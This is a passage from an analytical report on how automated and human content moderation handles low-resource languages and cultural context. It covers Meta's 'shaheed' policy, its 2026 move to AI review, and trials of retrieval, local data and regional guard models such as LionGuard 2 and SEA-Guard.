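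Even then, the post should stay up if it reports on, neutrally discusses or condemns the person. Meta had proposed a similar test with six signals of violence, including military language and references to arson or looting, but the Board kept only three of them.

The invented posts below concern a militant commander on Meta's list.

| Post | Old rule | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour writes that "Shaheed [name]" grew up on her street | Removed | Probably allowed |
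| A newspaper quotes his family calling him "shaheed" | Removed | Allowed |
| A user posts a photograph of him with a rifle and the caption "shaheed" | Removed | Removed |
| A newspaper prints the same photograph with a report on his funeral | Removed | Allowed |
| A follower praises "Shaheed [name]" for killing civilians | Removed | Removed |

The neighbour's post is only "probably" allowed because Meta still removes references to listed people when the writer's intention is unclear. She would be safest saying explicitly that she is not praising him, which few people would think to do.

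The new test should spare many harmless posts, but it requires more cultural grounding than the ban did. A system can recognise a rifle without being able to process Arabic. To distinguish the newspaper's use of the photograph from the other user's, it has to interpret the purpose of each post. Meta itself noted that it may be hard to judge at scale whether a post with such a photograph is neutral discussion.

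The Board was finishing its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. It delayed publication, studied how people used the word during the war that followed, and kept its recommendations. Meta then tried the new guidance on real posts from markets where the word is common and concluded that the three signals, together with its other rules, caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech. In July 2024 Meta committed to adopting the test in full, and its *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* confirms that the company changed the policy.

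### A translation that added "terrorist"

In October 2023, the news site 404 Media reported a different kind of failure, in Instagram's automatic translation. A user's profile contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". Instagram translated this into a sentence about Palestinian terrorists fighting for their freedom. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem, but did not explain the cause in its apology.

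This was an error in a translation feature, not a moderation decision, but it still matters for translate-then-classify. The software added an accusation that the original did not contain, whereas the usual objection to that method is that translation loses meaning. A classifier that received only the English would have had good reason to flag the profile.

The translation system may have learned to associate Palestinians with terrorism from its training text, much as models may have learned to associate "Allahu akbar" with terrorism. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The incident is also weak evidence of how often translations go wrong, because people share the shocking ones and ignore the rest.

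### Commercial classifiers in English

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services by sending them about five million queries from four datasets. All five services missed too much hate speech that relied on coded messages, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also too often flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and harmless text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. Words for groups, such as "black", often influenced their decisions. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

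The audit used English text, so neither translation nor a shortage of data in the language can explain these errors. The errors support the critics' worry about counter-speech, but they also suggest that some failures in Tamil or Arabic would remain even if models handled those languages as well as English.

The audit tested services that businesses rely on, so it comes closer to real use than most experiments. But each website chooses its own threshold for removal and may send doubtful posts to a person, so its users could see more or fewer errors than the researchers did. The largest platforms also run their own systems, which outsiders cannot query in this way.

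### What users and moderators report

For most languages, testimony is the main evidence about live moderation. Elswah and colleagues studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. They interviewed users, content creators, moderators, language activists and company staff, held focus groups and roundtables, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. Partner organisations in Tunisia, Kenya, India and Peru put the researchers in touch with participants and reviewed the work.

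Users complained about hate speech and harassment that platforms left up, and they also worried about losing harmless posts. Tamil and Quechua speakers were more likely than the other users to think that companies wanted to silence them. Users can reliably report what disappeared, but they rarely know whether a rule, a classifier or a confused moderator was responsible. The survey also covered frequent users, who probably encounter moderation more often than most people.

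Moderators know more about how decisions are made. Elswah and colleagues found that four outsourcing companies dominate content moderation in the four languages, and that moderators are often overworked and underpaid. The companies give too little weight to cultural knowledge when hiring. Some moderators need only a basic understanding of English to be assigned English-language posts from anywhere in the world. An Indian post that uses "shuttlecock" as a slur could therefore reach a moderator who knows only the badminton term and has little time to look it up because of a quota.

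JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform that serves several countries, instead has moderators review posts in their native language, and its users seem more satisfied. This is encouraging evidence for using local reviewers, although Elswah and colleagues are unsure whether the method would work on a large scale. Users may also like JamiiForums for other reasons.

Many users try to avoid moderation by changing letters, replacing words with emojis or posting unrelated material alongside anything they expect a platform to restrict. Some Quechua speakers write in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often leave Quechua posts unmoderated. This protects them from wrongful removal, but also protects anyone who posts abuse in Quechua. Altered spellings are also a problem for classifiers, because a disguise is weak evidence of the writer's intentions if people disguise harmless and abusive posts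 in the same way.

### Why more data might not be enough

Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 experts about why automated moderation works poorly in the same four languages. Fifteen were native speakers of one of these languages. Twelve were academics, and four worked on safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. The experts wanted more data, but many argued that this alone would not solve the problem.

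Hateful language changes over time. A Swahili researcher recalled that people spread hatred around Kenya's 2007–08 election with the word *madoadoa*, or "spots". In the 2022 election, they adapted a popular song, *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), for the same purpose. A classifier trained on posts from the earlier election would not have learned to flag the song. Updating it to flag every mention of the song would also have flagged posts by fans.

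Researchers need recent posts from platforms to follow such changes, but these posts have become harder to get. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, and TikTok limited its research access to the United States and Europe. Some local researchers now collect posts by hand or ask people to donate WhatsApp messages, which gives them small and uneven datasets. Others have stopped studying online harm in their regions.

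The available text may also represent the wrong variety of a language. Quechua experts criticised companies' use of old Bible translations and colonial-era texts. Kenyan researchers said Google Translate favoured outdated forms of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, while Tanzanians said it favoured Kenyan Sheng over their standard Swahili. Training a model on more text of the same kind would improve its handling of varieties that its users don't write.

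Software can discard crucial information before text reaches a classifier. Some systems trim words to their stems, and one reduced a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, to a stem that means "sprout". More labelled examples can't help a classifier that receives only the stem, just as they can't help it separate posts that become identical when translated into English. This argument has weakened now that large language models are widely used, since they don't normally trim words to stems, although they can still split them badly.

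The experts' complaints about money apply to any kind of model. One who had worked at Meta said its safety team prioritized the United States because companies earn most of their revenue in Western markets. A Quechua linguist said that Google, when approached about building a collection of Quechua text, suggested that the linguists work as volunteers. Small companies reported that large ones were interested in their tools and datasets only if these were free.

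Experts who build local tools benefit if platforms pay for them, but they are also the people most likely to know where the tools fail. The two studies agree, but this is weaker evidence than it might seem because they cover the same languages and share a researcher, Mona Elswah. Neither compares a system trained on more data with one that also has paid local experts, so the claim that more data alone would not be enough is still an informed judgement.

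### Meta replaces reviewers with AI

On March 19, 2026, Meta announced that it would rely more on AI systems built on large language models and less on outside moderators, Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, and Meta planned to replace 90% of its review staff, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

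Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual rollout in which Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only if it consistently outperforms current methods. People still handle the highest-stakes decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. A student in Tunis who appeals the removal of one post might not get a human reviewer.

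Meta says that its new systems understand cultural nuance, regional code words and slang. As an example, it describes a fake sporting-goods website that its AI detected from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Detecting such a site requires little of the cultural knowledge that a moderator needs to recognise a prayer or a parody. The results Meta gives by policy area concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation. For sexual solicitation, the AI caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Such posts probably depend less on culture for their meaning than hate speech or religious language does.

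Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and Meta says its new ones cover the languages of 98% of people online. Someone who speaks Quechua and Spanish could count as covered because of Spanish, even if the new systems couldn't process Quechua. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, a statement by the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), misstates the claim as covering 98% of the languages that people online speak, which would be a much greater achievement.

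*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises what Meta employees told The Guardian in November 2026. They called the change a mess and said the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts they should have left up. They also said some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and wrongly moderated users found it harder to get help. Employees who deal with complaints see an unusually large share of failures, so their account is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does.

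The training method could explain some of the failures. The models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. If a moderator from another country misjudged Tunisian slang for years, a model trained on those decisions could repeat the mistakes. It would also learn the old ban on "shaheed" from decisions made before the rule changed, unless Meta removed or relabelled them.

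### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves open

Meta told The Guardian that, in its latest tests, the new systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content and found 10% more violations. Reducing both kinds of error at once is a real improvement, and on platforms this large it could prevent many wrongful removals.

The size of the improvement depends on the original share of removals that were wrongful, which the statement does not give. A 13% reduction could mean that wrongful removals fell from 40% of all removals to about 35%, or from 4% to about 3.5%.

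An average can also hide a large loss in small languages. The invented figures below assume that human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language.

| | Decisions | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced languages | 9,500 | 950 (10%) | 760 (8%) |
| Low-resource languages | 500 | 50 (10%) | 110 (22%) |
| All languages | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 870 (8.7%) |

If the AI made 13% fewer mistakes overall but more than twice as many in low-resource languages, both Meta and its employees would be right. AI might instead bring its greatest improvement in those languages, because human reviewers often judge dialects they don't speak. Errors on counter-speech could also rise while the overall error rate falls.

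The figure also depends on who decided what counted as a mistake. If experienced reviewers in another country labeled the Tunisian posts, a model that shared their misunderstandings would score well. The figure may go out of date quickly, too. The Decoder reports that Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and two models with the same average score could fail in different languages.

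Meta could reasonably say that it can't measure a small improvement in every language. If people are wrong 10% of the time in one language and AI is wrong 8.7% of the time, a tester would need about 7,900 checked decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But detecting a rise from 10% to 22% would take only about 140 from each, so checking for serious failures would be practical even in dozens of small languages if informed local speakers supplied the correct verdicts.

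### Who can see accuracy by language

The Oversight Board has asked Meta for such figures several times. After a case about a Punjabi post, it recommended publishing error rates by country and language for each rule. In the "shaheed" opinion, it asked for results comparable across languages or regions from the classifiers that enforce the policy on dangerous individuals. Meta answered that it would keep assessing accuracy but did "not intend to collect and share this data", citing limitations it did not specify.

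The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. These languages include French and Spanish but not Arabic, Hindi, Tamil, Swahili or Quechua. A post that mixes French with Maghrebi Arabic has no obvious place in such a report, even when the writer lives in Paris.

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research in October 2026 on how companies should use language models for moderation. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, and it asked the public for evidence on low-resource languages, when to send posts to human reviewers, and how to audit the models. This access could help the Board find problems that outsiders cannot see, but researchers in Nairobi or Chennai could check its conclusions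 only if Meta allowed it to publish the underlying results. In March, the Board's co-chairs had urged Meta to release test results showing how its models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, warned the Board in its response about harm that moderation misses. One of its examples is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" and "Jews" sound alike. If Meta published only its rate of wrongful removals, leaving this video up would not make that rate any worse.

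## Trials of local data, retrieval and training

In the trials so far, models have gained the most from training on text that local people wrote. Retrieved notes also help people and models that lack a relevant fact, while English data adapted to other cultures has worked only slightly better than plain translation. None of the trials measured results on a live social network, and each required a decision about whose reading of a post the system should learn.

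### Web notes for Korean comments

In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval system for moderators who don't know the culture behind the posts they judge. In a preliminary study, two graduate students from Indonesia and Germany judged 16 Korean comments in English translation and got 56% right. Both thought it offensive to say that "pro-Japanese collaborators" should be rooted out. In Korea, the phrase refers to people who helped the Japanese colonial government, and condemning them is widely accepted.

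The system works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o picks out phrases that may need explaining, searches the web and writes a factual note. It does not yet judge whether the comment is offensive.
2. Three copies of GPT-4o read the comment with the note, and each gives a verdict. If all three agree, their verdict is final.
3. If they disagree, three people who are not Korean read the comment and the same note, and the majority decides.

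The researchers first tried the notes on 12 hand-picked comments. With notes, the accuracy of three non-Korean people rose from 0.22 to 0.61, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.67 to 0.92, a gain of three comments. The people judged the same comments twice, first without notes, so practice may explain some of their improvement. They could also answer "I don't know", which is probably why they started so far below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

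The full system then judged 171 comments, also chosen for their cultural content. It got 78% right, compared with 71% for a GPT-4o baseline. The three models agreed on 143 comments and were right about 112 of them. People decided the other 28 and were right about 21.

The notes seem to have helped much less here than in the small test. On the 143 comments that the models settled, accuracy was 72% for the baseline and 78% for the system. Accuracy did not improve on comments that depended on factual knowledge, such as the name of an organisation (76% in both cases), but it rose from 65% to 81% on those about internet culture. GPT-4o may already have had most of the facts and needed more help with memes and slang.

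The human step also added less than it first appears. Park and colleagues compare the people's 75% on the hard comments with GPT-4o's 43%, the lowest score of the three model moderators. The other two scored 57% and 61%. The models split two to one on each of the 28 hard comments, so we can work out how often their majority was right. If it was right on *m* comments, the models gave 2*m* + (28 − *m*) correct verdicts in total. Their scores imply 45, so *m* is 17. Using people instead of the models' majority therefore got four more comments right out of 171, or about 2%. On the seven factual comments, the models' majority was right every time and the people were right five times. On the other 21, which depended on sentiment or internet culture, the people were right 16 times and the models' majority 10.

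The comments that no person saw are a bigger problem. The models agreed on a wrong verdict for 31 of the 143, and the system can't correct these errors. Korean annotators had disagreed about 17 of the 31, so some of the labels are contested, but the other 14 look like clear mistakes. Retrieved notes can also be wrong. All the models and people read the same note, so a false statement in it could mislead everyone, and their agreement wouldn't reveal the error. A platform could have a Korean reader check a random tenth of the unanimous verdicts. This would catch only about three of the 31 errors, but over time it would show how common such errors are.

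### Explanations from two minorities in Bangladesh

A web search can find only published material. For *Mod-Guide*, researchers asked members of two minorities in Bangladesh, Hindus and the Indigenous Chakma, to share posts they found insensitive and explain why. The researchers especially wanted posts that the majority tended to see as harmless. Eleven people from each community contributed through private Facebook and WhatsApp groups for about a month in late 2024. They explained their objections using scripture, custom and their own experience. The corpus contains 132 examples in Bengali, 53 about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma.

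In one example, a Muslim user mocks people who guard Hindu temples and offers to help if the idols need breaking. A participant explained that many worshippers need a visible or imagined form through which to approach God.

The software cuts the examples and explanations into short pieces and converts each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user enters a post, GPT-4 writes a search query, and the software fetches the two pieces whose embeddings are closest to the query's. GPT-4 then reads these pieces with the post and comments on the post in Bengali, in a role such as teacher, mediator or judge.

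Retrieval changed some of GPT-4's answers. One post told people who wanted the army to leave the Chakma's home region that they didn't know how little they knew. GPT-4 found nothing hurtful in the post until retrieval was added, when it called the post dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording. An Indigenous-rights expert considered the answer with retrieval more accurate. Few platforms would remove such a post, though, and a system that did could end up policing political argument. Retrieval also failed in places, and GPT-4 overlooked a vulgar insult aimed at Indigenous women in another post both with and without it.

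The evaluation can't show how accurate the tool is. The test posts came from the corpus, so the search could find the community's explanation of the very post under review. Participants had called all of these posts insensitive, so a tool that objected to everything would have looked good. Two experts reviewed the answers to ten posts. Another 15 people chose which moderator role gave the most useful feedback, but did not compare answers with and without retrieval. A fairer test would keep some examples out of the corpus and add harmless posts on the same subjects.

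The method does have the practical advantage that anyone who disagrees with an explanation can find it in the corpus and correct it, which is much harder with something a model learned in training.

### Adapted English data

Developers can also put local knowledge into training data. *CultureGuard* tries to do this without any human input, in four stages:

1. A language model sorts English safety examples into general ones (about 75%) and culturally specific ones (25%).
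2. Another model rewrites the specific ones for each target culture. For India, a request for a fake Social Security card to get a job might become one for a fake Aadhaar card, the national identity card, to get a SIM card. Four models then vote on whether the new version is safe, and the pipeline keeps it only if the result matches the original label.
3. Google Translate puts the examples into eight languages.
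4. Filters remove poor translations and any example whose label changes when the software translates it back into English.

*CultureGuard* also reports how much each stage helped. A guard model trained on plain translations had an average F1 score of 80.0 across several tests, and cultural adaptation raised it to 81.0. Extra adversarial examples and stricter filtering brought it to 82.4. On the culturally specific prompts in the project's own test, adaptation raised the score from 93.0 to 94.8. But PolyGuard, trained largely on plain translations, scored 95.1 on the same prompts. PolyGuard was one of the four models that voted on the labels, which may have raised its score, but the test still gives little reason to prefer adapted data to a larger translated set.

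Adapted data can't fully replace data written locally, because every item starts from a harm that someone recorded in English. The rewriting model could produce "shuttlecock" as an Indian slur only if it had learned the slur in training, and even then it might not use it. The label check also discards some of the most informative cases, such as remarks that are harmless in the United States but insulting in India, because their labels should change during adaptation. The method is better suited to crimes and scams that exist in many countries under different names, but even there the researchers found that some adaptations were superficial and other texts were unchanged.

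### Local comments in Singapore

Singapore offers a more direct test of local data. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) described a Singlish classifier that beat widely used moderation services by 14% at separating harmful from harmless text. Its successor also handles Chinese, Malay and, to some extent, Tamil. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained the same design on different data.

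| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Public English datasets | 45.3 |
| Comments from Singaporean forums | 80.3 |
| Both | 81.5 |

This is a very large difference, but culture may not explain all of it. The final training set had about 20,300 local comments and only 3,800 public English texts, so the local classifier probably had more examples to learn from. Its training data also resembled many of the tests in style and topic. That resemblance would also benefit a platform in Singapore, but it makes the effect of cultural knowledge hard to isolate.

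A classifier trained only on Singlish had an F1 score of 50.9 on a Tamil test, but adding Malay and Tamil translations made by GPT-4o-mini to the training data lowered the score to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translator weakened toxic comments or got their meaning wrong. The final system used some public English data instead of the translations and scored 66.5. CultureGuard had better results with translation, perhaps partly because it used different software and filters, and its tests also consisted mostly of translated text.

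On the same benchmark, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 in Singlish, while the best general service scored 69.6. It lost this lead in Tamil, where services from Google and Meta scored about 73, because its training data contained almost no native Tamil.

### Regional and general models on the same test

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (*SEA-Guard*, 2026) trained guard models for Southeast Asia and compared them with general ones on SEA-SafeguardBench, which uses requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The table shows precision–recall scores for requests in the local languages. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

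| Model | Local topics | Local taboos |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 22 |
| LionGuard 2 (Singapore) | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| PolyGuard 8B (multilingual) | 95.5 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (general) | 98.0 | 47.6 |
| ShieldGemma 27B (general) | 96.0 | 59.4 |
| SEA-Guard 4B (regional) | 98.8 | 61.2 |
| SEA-Guard 12B (regional) | 99.0 | 61.7 |

Regional training made the most difference on taboos. The smallest SEA-Guard model scored almost 14 points higher than a general model twice its size, but only 2 points higher than the much larger ShieldGemma. A platform may therefore be able to get similar results from a large general model, at a higher running cost. LionGuard's scores were low partly because the test includes languages it was not built for, such as Thai and Burmese. They still show that a model fitted to one country may not work well in neighbouring countries.

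SEA-Guard's training data is synthetic. Language models given instructions about local topics and invented local personas wrote roughly 870,000 examples per language, and a model labelled each one by reasoning about it ten times. Native speakers then checked a sample and rated about 80% of it as high quality and 8% as poor in both writing and labelling. The same team led the work on the training data and the benchmark, so the benchmark may favour the team's models.

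Adding data sometimes hurt performance. In early experiments, general safety data made SEA-Guard worse on cultural content. Tan and colleagues left out some public English datasets because including them lowered F1 by as much as 30%.

### Borrowing data from related languages

A platform without enough Hindi data might use Urdu data instead. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, tested this idea in 14 languages. They trained a separate Llama 3 model on hate-speech data from each language and tested each model on all 14. They then grouped languages whose models worked well on one another, such as Urdu, Hindi and Bengali, and trained models on these groups and on all the languages together. The table gives F1 scores for seven of the languages.

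| Test language | Own data | All 14 languages | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 90 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 83 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 80 |
| Korean | 75 | 71 | 75 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| English | 96 | 98 | 97 |

Training on clusters raised scores in 12 of the 14 languages and lowered none. The paper's text gives an average gain of 5.6 points, but its table implies about 2.9. Pooling all the languages raised scores in English and Spanish but lowered them sharply in Persian, Malay, Bengali and Hindi, so more data alone can't explain why clusters worked. The researchers chose the clusters using the same test results, which may exaggerate the gains somewhat, although they found similar patterns with two other models.

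Training data from one language can work well for another. A model trained only on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, as high as the model trained on Hindi itself. But the models transferred best on open abuse. The Urdu model often missed Bengali sarcasm that the Bengali model caught. A model trained on Spanish recognised crude insults against Chinese feminists but missed an attack on women that relied on a story about a Tang dynasty emperor. The Korean-trained model handled such references much better. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared culture may explain this, but they did not measure it. Of the factors they did measure, similarity between languages predicted transfer best, though only moderately well (a correlation of 0.46).

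### Costs and changing meanings

The gains below have different baselines and tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Measured gain | Main cost | When a word changes meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web notes | 7 points in accuracy for the full system, including human review | A search and several model calls per post | The search may find the new meaning |
| Community explanations | Accuracy not measured | Participants' time and trust | Someone adds or edits an entry |
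| Adapted English data | 1 point in F1 over translation | Computing | Developers need new examples and must retrain |
| Local comments | 35 points in F1 over public English data | Collecting and labelling comments | Developers need new labels and must retrain |
| Related languages | About 3 points in F1 over a language's own data | Labels in each related language | The new meaning may not exist in the other languages |

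Retraining can take little time and computing power. LionGuard 2 takes its embeddings from OpenAI and trains only a small classifier on top of them, which takes about a minute on an ordinary processor. Training a version of Llama Guard on similar data took 16 hours on a powerful graphics chip. It scored 4 points higher on one Singlish test and slightly lower on another. LionGuard 2 depends on OpenAI, however, and a change to the embeddings could force its developers to retrain and retest it.

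When some Kenyans began using the song *sipangwi* to spread hatred, a note about its new use could have been added for retrieval sooner than new labels could have been collected for training. But if the note didn't mention that fans also used the song harmlessly, the model could have flagged them, and if nobody removed the note after the election, it could have caused errors for years. Each note should therefore include a date, a source and a description of harmless uses.

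### Who speaks for a culture?

All of these systems depend on the judgement of particular people or models. Most of the Hindu participants in *Mod-Guide* came from underprivileged castes. The paper presents this as a counterweight to the readings of dominant castes, but acknowledges that its sample can't represent every division within the two communities. Sect also matters, since the Hindu expert who reviewed the tool noted that some schools of Hinduism reject idols. The statement "Hindus should not worship idols" could therefore come from a Hindu arguing with another Hindu, or from a member of the majority telling a minority how to pray.

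Other projects involved even fewer local people. For example, only two of SEA-Guard's 32 native speakers were Thai. Two people can check whether a Thai sentence sounds natural, but they can't represent the views of both Bangkok residents and Malay-speaking Muslims in the far south.

In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) built a filter that scores chatbot answers in Arabic and English for harm and, separately, for conformity with norms widely recognised in Arab societies. They drew topics from users' complaints about a chatbot's answers, then added more. The topics include gender roles, sexuality and blasphemy, on which local norms may be oppressive. The best version's scores were slightly closer to human ratings than those of larger models given written instructions, with an average error of 0.79 against 0.91 on a five-point scale. This is evidence that training can teach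 local norms more effectively than prompting.

The project deliberately does not model differences among Arab communities, and its annotators agreed only moderately. Four language models rated the training examples. The researchers averaged the ratings for harm but used the lowest one for culture, so the strictest model's rating became the culture score. People who complain may also have stricter views than people who don't.

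Suppose an Egyptian woman quotes a preacher's words about obedient wives in order to reject them. A moderation system needs local knowledge to recognise the quotation and her purpose. But if it was trained to enforce prevailing norms, it might identify her purpose correctly and flag the post because of it. FanarGuard is meant for chatbots, but a platform that applied a score like FanarGuard's to posts would run the same risk.

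Local people are the best source on what a post means, but that does not give the majority a right to decide what everyone may say. A platform can use local knowledge to interpret the woman's post and still judge it by a rule that protects dissent. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes the wider system around FanarGuard, explains that users of the filter can set separate thresholds for harm and culture. They could therefore enforce the harm threshold and ignore the culture threshold, but the same control would let a government demand stricter enforcement of the culture threshold.

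### What training data should record

A label of "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't give a model the reasons people chose it. Better records would include the information annotators used, as in this invented entry for the doctor who mocks a seller of cow-urine *amrit*.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | Reply to a seller's video, March 2026; the doctor often debunks health claims |
| Speaker's purpose | To mock a false cure |
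| Target | The seller's claim, not Hindus |
| Dialect and script | Hindi with English medical terms, in Latin letters |
| Annotators' background | Ten Hindi speakers from four states; religion, caste and profession where they chose to give them |
| Disagreement | Eight would allow the post; two think it insults a sacred substance |

Each record should include the date, because meanings change, and the version of the policy that the annotators applied, so that developers can remove labels based on an old rule. The data should include both sincere and mocking posts that use the same sacred words, so that a word such as *amrit* doesn't predict the label by itself.

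Information about annotators can be sensitive, especially caste, religion and sexuality. Five of the 11 Chakma participants in Mod-Guide did not answer a question about their gender. Projects should use broad categories, store the answers separately from names and let people decline to answer.

Many projects discard disagreement. Tan and colleagues, for example, removed comments on which their three labelling models did not agree. Developers could instead train a model on the share of annotators who saw a violation. If that share is *q* and the model's estimated probability of a violation is *p*, a standard training loss is

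L = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The loss is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For the doctor's post, training with this loss would push the model's score towards 0.2, whereas training on the majority label would push it towards 0. A platform could then send posts with middling scores to people who know the community.

Even the share *q* can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose ten Dalits, whom other castes once treated as untouchable, and ten other annotators judge two jokes about a surname common among Dalits. All ten Dalits and none of the others see a slur in the first joke, while five people in each group see one in the second. Both jokes get a *q* of 0.5, but the people targeted by the first joke seem to recognise an insult that the others miss. If the platform records each group's answers, it can decide openly whether to give the targets' reading more weight.
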